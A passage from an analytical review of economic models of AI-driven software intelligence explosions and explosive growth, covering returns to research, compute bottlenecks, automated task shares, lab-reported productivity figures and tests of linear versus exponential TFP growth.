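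*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes similar adjustments and arrives at 1.2. Forethought's shorter note on the three feedback loops cites that figure and gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of accelerating by itself.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

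| Estimate | Field or method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, chips growing | none | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, chips fixed | none | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly efficiency in running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

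Most of the central estimates are a little above one, though the chess estimate is about 0.8. But they agree partly because several start from the same record of progress in computer vision, and all come from years when computing power grew quickly. Counting authors can also bias r in either direction. For example, language models use ideas from computer vision, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people responsible.

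For a given r, the speed of an explosion depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Starting from today's pace, with training efficiency doubling every four and a half months, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that researchers help each other so much that doubling their number makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.5 and r is the same, the tenfold acceleration takes more than three and a half years.

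### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers spend much of their budget on chips for experiments, which a count of staff leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also tried a broader measure of research input. They put compute at about two thirds of research spending, growing at 1.3 log points a year, and staff at one third, growing at 0.85. The weighted average growth rate is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Efficiency growth of 3x a year then gives an r of 0.96, just below one, instead of 1.28.

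The threshold for r may also be higher than one, because the chips are fixed in a software explosion, so better software adds AI labour but no chips. If a one percent increase in labour adds only a third of a percent to research input, r has to exceed three. Even efficiency growth of 10x a year, which gives an r of 2.0 on the broader measure, would not be enough. Ho and Whitfill make the equivalent correction by dividing their estimates of r by three, which puts all the central estimates below one.

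This calculation assumes that labour can partly substitute for compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ from how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as relative prices changed. If σ were zero, companies would keep the same mix whatever the prices.

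Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they treated all research compute alike. They then accounted for the growing size of useful experiments, since a test that informs this year's largest training run has to be bigger than one that informed last year's. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the chips stay the same and compute starts with a two-thirds share. Research input rises 20-fold if σ is 2.58 and 4.6-fold if σ is one. If σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all, because the extra researchers have no extra compute for experiments. The actual increase in labour could be much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. That is enough for 20 million automated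 researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's systems.

More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute, but only if the experiments don't have to get larger. Eth and Davidson point out that if anyone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But suppose a company has enough compute for 20 experiments, each a twentieth the size of its final training run. An algorithm that doubles efficiency also doubles the effective size of the final run. If experiments still have to be a twentieth of that size, the company can still run only 20.

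A lot depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson add that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods such as prompting that need little compute. But researchers would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage from small tests alone. Whitfill and Wu had poor data on both research compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

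### Why efficiency and capability are separate conditions

A model with a single technology variable treats better AI as equivalent to a larger amount of AI. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. In this model, capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given chip does on them.

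Efficiency alone isn't enough because people become the bottleneck. Imagine a laboratory with 1,000 researchers where AI can do half the tasks, and where research moves only as fast as its slowest task. If AI becomes infinitely efficient, its half takes no time, and all 1,000 people can work on the other half. Research gets twice as fast and then stops speeding up. In general the ceiling on research capacity is

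L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, tasks can make up for each other to some extent, and the ceiling in the example is about six times the original speed.

Greater AI capability alone does not produce a software-only explosion because the chips can do only a limited amount of work. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its chips can do the work of 1,000 more. Teaching the AI more tasks spreads the chips' work more widely, but the total never exceeds the work of 2,000 researchers. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

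An explosion therefore requires two returns to exceed one:

r_E = g_E/g_R > 1 and r_C = g_C/((1 − σ)·g_R) > 1

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research input, and g_C is the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The efficiency returns, r_E, are the same as r in the simpler models. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for each doubling of research.

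### From time horizons to an automated share

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems a set of software and research tasks and pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. METR then fits a curve to each system's results, and the system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. For leading systems, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023 onwards.

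Getting from there to r_C takes five steps.

1. Tadepalli assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. This is cruder than METR's definition, but only the growth rate of the horizon enters the calculation, and METR finds the same doubling time for 80 percent reliability as for 50 percent.

2. The next requirement is the distribution of working hours across tasks of different lengths. In the part of METR's suite with measured human times, 74 percent of the hours belong to tasks longer than four hours. Beyond four hours, Tadepalli fits a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). The estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon leaves 2^(−1.31), or 40 percent, of the remaining work to people. When the horizon rises from four hours to eight, the human-only share falls from 74 to 30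 percent. At sixteen hours it is 12 percent.

3. A doubling every 131 days is 1.93 log points a year. Multiplying by k gives 2.53, the annual rate at which the human-only share shrinks.

4. Part of that comes from bigger training runs, which a software explosion rules out. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent to software, which leaves 1.16.

5. Dividing by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of 3.45.

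The weakest step is the distribution of task lengths. Only 15 tasks in the sample are longer than four hours. Of the 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more, only five have a measured time, and the longest measured one took 18.5 hours. METR also chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths are weak evidence of how researchers spend their time. When Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k drops to 0.52. Each doubling of the horizon then automates 30 percent of the remaining work instead of 60, and with the other inputs unchanged r_C falls to about 1.4.

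METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. They have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they average 3.2 of the 16 features that METR lists as making real work messy. A system that can do an eight-hour task of this kind may well fail at an eight-hour research task with an unclear goal.

### What the 49 percent means

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test (1.17 log points a year). The other three get a sixth each: pretraining efficiency (0.99), computer vision (0.92) and the part of pretraining progress that doesn't depend on scale (0.09). The average is 0.92, so r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

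Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49 percent of draws. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it only summarises the input ranges. Because the baseline is so close to one, modest changes to those ranges would change the percentage substantially. r_E would be 1.36 using only the estimate for running models, and 0.10 using only the scale-independent estimate, which is arguably the relevant one when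 training runs stop growing.

The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, and this comparison doesn't depend on the growth of research input, which appears in both. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent, and the rest comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

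These percentages apply only within the model, which leaves out experimental compute. If σ between labour and experiments is near zero, both conditions could hold without an explosion. The model also assumes that some work always remains human-only, so it never reaches full automation, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only a gain in efficiency. These last two simplifications could make an explosion more likely than the model suggests. The data also cover different periods, as the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

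### A threshold of 15 percent per index point

Cunningham and colleagues don't try to model how AI does research. They put numbers on as many terms of the loop gain as they can:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at one because efficiency and research input both roughly triple each year. They use 6.5, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for the response of capability to efficiency. Progress then accelerates by itself if the remaining term exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index makes a company's research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 percent.

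To see whether it does, they start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code. Studies at the time had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which gives a loop gain of 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold to reach the threshold.

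Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens their conclusion, but two other things weaken it.

The 9 percent is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more, just as the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

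The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent per point, so 9 percent exceeds it. If efficiency grows 1.5x a year, the threshold is about 42 percent. This calibration therefore depends on the rate of efficiency growth, as Tadepalli's does, though the two look quite different.

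Cunningham and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the middle term from budgets. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage gain in research from one percent more of that input. Older evidence suggests that one more index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI labour of the old quality. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the budget spent on running AI gives the gain in research per point. To reach the 15 percent threshold, that share would have to be about half if a point is equivalent to 30 percent more labour, and the whole budget if it is equivalent to 15 percent. Companies haven't published the share, but it can't have been close to half before coding agents became common.

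### What the laboratories could publish

Several of the missing numbers sit in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would give the growth of efficiency
- research spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI for research, and how fast each is growing
- an index of the prices they pay, because wages rise while the price of compute falls
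- efficiency gains measured at several scales of training
- the share of technical advances that AI produced

They also suggest experiments. A company could give teams random amounts of labour and compute and see which teams make more progress. This would measure σ directly but would be expensive. A cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. To measure the value of an index point, a company could give a randomly chosen half of its researchers early access to a better model.

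### What the laboratories have reported

Companies have mostly published figures on how much they use AI, several of which Chan and colleagues collect. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports much the same for work that involves code.

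Other figures come closer to measuring speed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. In METR's early 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, well below the 4x reported by Anthropic's staff.

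These reports establish that AI does a large and fast-growing part of the work, but not how much research has sped up. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same project then takes 70 + 30/8, or about 74 percent, of the time it used to, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.36. An increase in lines of code can also come from longer programs, or from experiments that researchers would have skipped when code took longer to write. Those experiments have some value, but less than the ones researchers would have chosen first.

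People are poor judges of their own speed as well. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real issues from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. AI slowed them down, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. The companies also have an incentive to report large gains, because their customers and investors like to hear about them.

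The figure for supervised work is more useful, because it resembles the automated share in Tadepalli's model. It rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so the human share fell from 99 to 74 percent, or 0.70 log points a year. If software again accounts for 46 percent of this, the capability returns are about 0.96, compared with Tadepalli's 3.45. This is a very rough check, with two data points from one company. It probably understates what AI could do, because companies take time to hand work over. The pace may also be increasing. Still, the check suggests that capability returns could be much closer to the threshold than time horizons imply.

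A reported speed-up can also be tested against efficiency data. If research effort quadrupled and λ is one, efficiency should at first improve four times as fast, which would turn growth of 3x a year into 81x. Nobody has reported growth close to that. With a λ of 0.5, the pace would only double, to 9x a year, which is within the range of published estimates. The faster rise in Anthropic's index scores since late 2025 is consistent with a doubling, but a change of training method could also explain it. Figures on training compute would help to separate the two explanations, but Cunningham and colleagues find them scarce for models released since 2024.

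## Calibrating models of economy-wide explosive growth

A software forecast can measure all progress as gains in algorithmic efficiency. A forecast for the whole economy also has to cover chips, farms, factories and hospitals, and their measures of progress can't simply be added up. Economists handle this by estimating how much each kind of progress adds to a shared outcome, such as the amount of work AI can do.

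### Adding up software, chips and general technology

In a simplified version of the many-sector model by Davidson and colleagues, the amount of work AI can do is X = S·H·K, where S is software efficiency, H is the quality of chip technology and K is the capital invested in chips. A 1% increase in any of the three increases the amount of AI work by 1%.

AI does a share f of the tasks in software research, chip research, general research and the production of goods. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is one, a one percent rise in AI work raises a sector's input by f percent. Suppose λ is one, the number of people is constant, and X grows at a rate g.

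1. Research input for software grows at f_S·g, so in steady growth software improves at f_S·g/β_S.
2. By the same reasoning, chip technology improves at f_H·g/β_H.
3. General research raises TFP at f_A·g/β_A.
4. Output grows at that rate plus f_Y·g, because AI also produces goods. If people invest a constant share of output, capital grows as fast as output does.

Adding the growth of S, H and K gives the growth of X that the loop can sustain. If this is more than g, growth feeds on itself and becomes explosive. The condition therefore has four terms:

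f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/β_A + f_Y > 1

Davidson and colleagues set β at 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general technology, taking the last two from the historical estimates of Bloom and co-authors. This gives:

f_S + 5·f_H + 0.32·f_A + f_Y > 1

Automating one percent of chip research therefore contributes as much to explosive growth as automating five percent of software research or about fifteen percent of general research. Davidson and colleagues put the threshold for explosive growth at 13 percent if AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere, 17 percent if it automates only software and chip research, and 20 percent if it automates only chip research. Calculating the thresholds by hand from the simplified condition gives nearly the same numbers. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the chip β doubled.

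| Where AI automates a share f of tasks | Sum of the terms | Threshold for f | With a chip β of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.32·f | 13.7% | 20.7% |
| Software and chip research | 6·f | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Chip research alone | 5·f | 20% | 40% |

Software research alone only just reaches the threshold at full automation. General research alone can't reach it at all.

### How much depends on one series about chips

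Chips supply five of the 7.32 points in the first row, and those five points are estimated from a single history of transistor counts and research spending between 1971 and 2014. A doubled β is plausible, since Bloom and co-authors got 0.39 from Intel's research alone, though Intel doesn't represent the industry well.

The choice of unit can have the same effect. The condition requires that one percent more H gives one percent more AI work from the same capital. Suppose doubling a chip's transistor count raises the computation a dollar buys by only 41 percent. Chip progress in the relevant unit is then half as fast as growth in the transistor count, and the chip term falls from 5 to 2.5, as if β had doubled.

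Even the higher thresholds are low compared with full automation. But f is the share of chip research that AI does at today's balance of costs, including running factories and testing silicon. Thinking only of chip design makes f easy to overestimate.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years.

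Putting these shares into the condition gives 1 for software, 0.25 for chip research, 0.02 for general research and 0.05 for production, for a total of 1.32. Doubling the chip β reduces the total to 1.19, so growth is still explosive. The estimate for software matters more. If r for software is 0.8 instead of 1, the total is 1.12. If r is 0.47, the value implied by the lowest estimate of efficiency growth, the total is 0.79 and growth fades. A little automation elsewhere thus reduces the break-even r for software by about a third, from 1 to 0.68.

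The condition gives no date, and in the equations the other sectors seem slow to contribute. With a software β of one and full automation, the growth rate of software is proportional to H·K, so it stays constant until chips improve or companies buy more of them. Better software speeds up chip research only through the 5 percent that AI does, so a millionfold gain in software efficiency only doubles the input to chip research (1,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2). At a tenfold improvement per year, that gain would take six years. Such a forecast relies on the idea production function holding at levels of efficiency far beyond any in the data.

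### Is a "year of progress" a stable unit?

Another approach converts AI research into TFP and reports the result in years of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI systems do about as much cognitive work as people, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

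They use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 to turn effort into progress, so r is 0.31. In one of their scenarios, TFP rises 50-fold in a decade, which they describe as 300 years of progress. This implies a normal growth rate of 1.3 percent a year, because growth at that rate for 300 years multiplies TFP by about 50.

According to the equation, if TFP starts out growing 1.3 percent a year, achieving this would require research input to grow almost sixfold every year for ten years, or about 40-million-fold in all. Such growth is implausible for a human workforce, but effective training compute has recently grown more than tenfold a year. Whether growth in compute can be converted into growth in research input depends on whether AI labour can replace human research labour on that scale.

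One advantage of measuring technological progress in years of normal growth is that the result doesn't depend on the scale used for technology. Squaring the measure of technology doubles both the total growth and the normal yearly growth, so the number of years stays the same. But the normal rate must be estimated from some period. American TFP grew 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, and at that rate a 50-fold rise would be about 650 years of progress.

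The bigger difficulty is that progress in a normal year is spread across many fields, but an explosion would be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. Suppose productivity rises 2,500-fold in half the economy and not at all in the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is one, overall productivity rises 50-fold. If it is 0.5, overall productivity only doubles, which would take 53 years at the normal rate.

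Their discussion also uses "technological progress" very broadly, to include scientific and other intellectual advances. A decade could easily bring a century's worth of progress in mathematics but only fifteen years' worth in medicine, so no single number of years would describe the decade's overall progress well.

### Explosive growth with low returns to research

Forecasters who doubt that research yields much can still predict very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from the toy economy described earlier, where growth explodes if r plus the exponent on capital exceeds one. That exponent is normally around 0.4 because production also needs workers, and investing more doesn't create more workers. If AI can do any job, investment can buy workers too, and the exponent rises towards one. With Bloom and co-authors' r of 0.32 for the American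 economy, an exponent above 0.68 is enough.

They then drop technological progress altogether. Output depends on ordinary capital and on workers, who may be people or AI systems, and people invest a constant share s of output in both. If an AI system that replaces one worker costs c dollars, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimate of c assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 3×10^22 a year. At the assumed hardware prices, that much computation costs around $15,000. The required saving rate is then 20 percent, which is ordinary for a rich country. At $50,000 per worker it would be 46 percent, and at $150,000 people would have to invest everything they produced.

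Growth in this second model is fast but steady. Erdil and Besiroglu call any growth above 30 percent a year explosive, but a growth rate that keeps rising also requires better technology. The key quantity in their model is the cost of an AI system that can fully replace a worker, which none of the usual measures of progress tracks. The $15,000 covers only computing, not a robot plumber's body or the land and power for a robot factory.

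They treat regulation, slow automation and shortages of this kind as serious objections, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The models discussed so far take the share of automated tasks as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run online, models it as a function of compute. Investment pays for chips and for hardware and software research, which together produce effective compute. The amount used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and the amount used to run trained models determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks. Their output adds to GDP, part of which pays for more compute.

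Users can set the following parameters:

- how much effective compute it takes to automate every task
- how easily AI and human work can replace each other
- the returns to hardware and software research
- physical limits on the efficiency of hardware
- how costly it is to expand the stock of chips and other capital quickly
- whether workers who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones or leave the workforce

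The first of these has a large effect on the results of any model of this type, and economic data provide very little evidence about it. If today's AI was trained with 10^26 effective operations, the hardest human task needs 10^36, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, full automation is ten years away. If the hardest task instead needs 10^46, full automation is twenty years away.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) similarly rank tasks by the computation they need. If there is always a long tail of harder tasks, output grows about as it did over the past century. If there is a limit to how hard tasks can be, AI eventually reaches it, and growth becomes up to ten times as fast. Their two scenarios with full automation take 20 years and 5 years, based on the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The models can be used to calculate how automation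 on a given schedule would affect output and wages, but not to confirm the schedule.

*GATE* also leaves out TFP growth that doesn't come from AI, so it needs no β for general technology. This avoids the worst-measured parameter in Davidson and colleagues' condition, but it removes the loop in which AI speeds up research on batteries or medicines.

### Weak links in production

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect much slower acceleration because of what they call weak links. In their model, every product requires many tasks, and doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Even if AI could do unlimited amounts of every task but one, the remaining task would limit output.

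They use the model to split past growth into its sources. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023, so by this account TFP mostly measures the spread of automation.

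The calculation requires knowing which tasks firms automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti got this information from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call the result a "heroic measurement". No official series exists to check it against.

The forecasts depend on which part of the economy the parameters come from. With parameters from American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. According to the draft, these numbers may change.

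In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### Weak links in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same idea to research. Its example assumes an elasticity of substitution between research tasks of 0.5, close to an estimate for the median scientific field. Machines account for a third of research spending and then become infinitely productive at their tasks.

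Progress becomes only 2.25 times as fast. At this elasticity, the machines' tasks account for a third of both the total delay and the cost. Removing the delay speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, and spending the saved money on the remaining tasks speeds it up by another factor of 1.5. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast.

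Taking over tasks from people makes a much bigger difference. The table shows the most that infinitely capable machines could achieve.

| Share of human research tasks automated | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25x |
| 25% | 4x |
| 53% | 10x |
| 90% | 225x |

These are initial gains, which shrink as ideas get harder to find. The fields that speed up also have to combine with those that don't, so bottlenecks reduce the effect a second time across the economy.

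Because of bottlenecks, a field can fall below the thresholds of 13 to 20 percent as AI becomes more productive. In the explosion condition, f is the percentage gain in research from one percent more AI work, and in Benjamin Jones's model this equals AI's share of spending. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in a field and receives a third of the spending, which puts the field well above the thresholds. If AI becomes 100 times as productive at those same tasks, its share falls to 5 percent, because the only tasks still holding research up are those done by people. To keep f at a third, AI would have to expand from half of the tasks to 91 percent of them.

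Davidson and colleagues answer the objection the same way, finding that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The two camps can agree on almost every equation but disagree about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks.

### Replies to the bottleneck models

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) replies to an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti that their model isn't particularly about AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines and people at every task, so it can't represent AI research that improves AI specifically, as in the software loop. Coey also argues that companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottleneck tasks, since improving those would be the most profitable. And if AI systems become something like digital workers, the slow growth of human labour would no longer limit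 output in the same way.

The point about a single stock of ideas is right, and models with separate sectors already address it. The argument about directed research is less decisive. Firms have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical record that Jones and Tonetti use already includes those attempts. For the argument to hold, AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be.

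Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent. Data from 1950 to 2023 can't settle this disagreement, since they contain almost no automation by systems like today's.

### The missing conversion rate between AI and output

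All these forecasts need an estimate of the percentage by which output rises when AI improves by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on this. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

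The history of computing gives a rough upper limit on how much each doubling of an older technology's power added to economic output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that period, the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. A factor of 100 million is 26.6 doublings, and 2 percent growth over fifty years makes an economy 2.7 times as large. Even if computers had caused all of that growth, each doubling would have added only 3.8 percent to output.

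At the same rate, a tenfold annual increase in effective compute would add about 13 percent a year to output. The recent rise in American productivity growth, from all causes, is about one percentage point. The comparison is loose because effective training compute doesn't measure how much AI people use. But converting AI progress into GDP at a fixed historical rate will probably give a result that is wrong by a large factor, and the rate could rise sharply once AI can do whole jobs.

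The conversion rate also determines whether economic feedback adds much to the software loop. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates if the loop gains for software and investment sum to more than one. Their figures imply a software gain of about 0.56, so the investment gain would have to exceed about 0.44. One percent more training compute raises their capability measure by 6.5 percent. If compute also makes up two thirds of research input, reaching that threshold would require one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise output, and with it investment in compute, by about 4 percent.

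GDP has grown far too slowly for this, since the economy would have had to nearly double over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the 16 points took more than a year, so revenue rose by at least 7 percent per point.

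That is above the threshold, but much of the growth came from new customers and wider use rather than from better models, and investors pay for much of the spending anyway. The loop would also weaken as AI companies became a large part of the economy, because their revenue can't outgrow GDP forever. Still, AI companies could finance an acceleration for several years while GDP barely responded.

Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration, confined to abilities such as optimising algorithms, is more likely in the near term than a broad one that raises output. Computers can check whether an algorithm runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI gets plenty of feedback on these tasks. Managing a hospital gives slower and vaguer feedback, and useful data may be scarce.

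In their model, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if a one percent gain in efficiency raises its annual improvement by more than one percent. Suppose the figure is 1.2 percent, and each one percent gain in efficiency also weakens the response of broad abilities to further gains by 0.3 percent. The sum for broad abilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below one, so their growth slows while efficiency accelerates. The reverse could happen if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to learn new jobs from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues propose linking records of the tasks people give to AI with their firms' output, which would show whether the conversion rate rises as models improve.

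## Testing for an explosion in economic data

Takeoff models predict that growth will accelerate if AI does a given share of research and production. Testing them therefore requires two series, one for the share of work that AI does and one for growth. Steady growth would be strong evidence against the models if AI had done most of the world's research for several years, but it is very weak evidence while people still do most of the work. Nobody publishes a reliable series for the automated share across the economy, so economists have mostly used growth data alone, checking whether past growth had the shape the models predict and whether recent data contain early signs of acceleration.

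### Why different curves fit the same data

Three hypothetical economies start at size 1 and initially grow at 2 percent a year. The first keeps adding 0.02 a year, so its growth is linear. The second keeps growing at 2 percent. In the third, the growth rate is 2 percent multiplied by the economy's size, which produces a hyperbola with a singularity in year 50.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbola |
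|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

After ten years, the economy heading for infinity is only 4 percent larger than the one whose growth rate is falling. The three curves are 1 + x, 1 + x + x²/2 + … and 1 + x + x² + …, where x is 0.02 times the number of years. They differ only in the terms from x² onwards, which are tiny while x is small.

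*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how long it takes to tell linear from exponential growth. If random errors in the level of TFP are about 1 percent, the two forecasts are two standard deviations apart after roughly ten years. Even a longer series may not show that growth will eventually level off, because such growth can closely follow an exponential or a hyperbola at first. Ord considers a hyperbola a successful model if it fits over a large range of capabilities, even if it fails well before the singularity.

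### Does TFP grow by constant amounts?

Philippon (2022) argued in *Additive Growth* that TFP rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If American TFP was 1 in 1947 and rose by 0.025 every year, it would have grown 2.5 percent at first, 1.25 percent forty years later and 1 percent after sixty years. Actual growth was close to this. On this view, the productivity slowdown happened because the same yearly increase is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

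In the 2026 paper, Jones and colleagues tested this more formally by forecasting American TFP ten years ahead from each year since 1890, once with a linear trend and once with an exponential one, allowing both trends to drift. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 percent weight. The data up to 1960 barely changed that, but since about 1980 nearly all the weight has been on the linear model, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The linear model also did better in most of the 23 countries they studied. The exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger.

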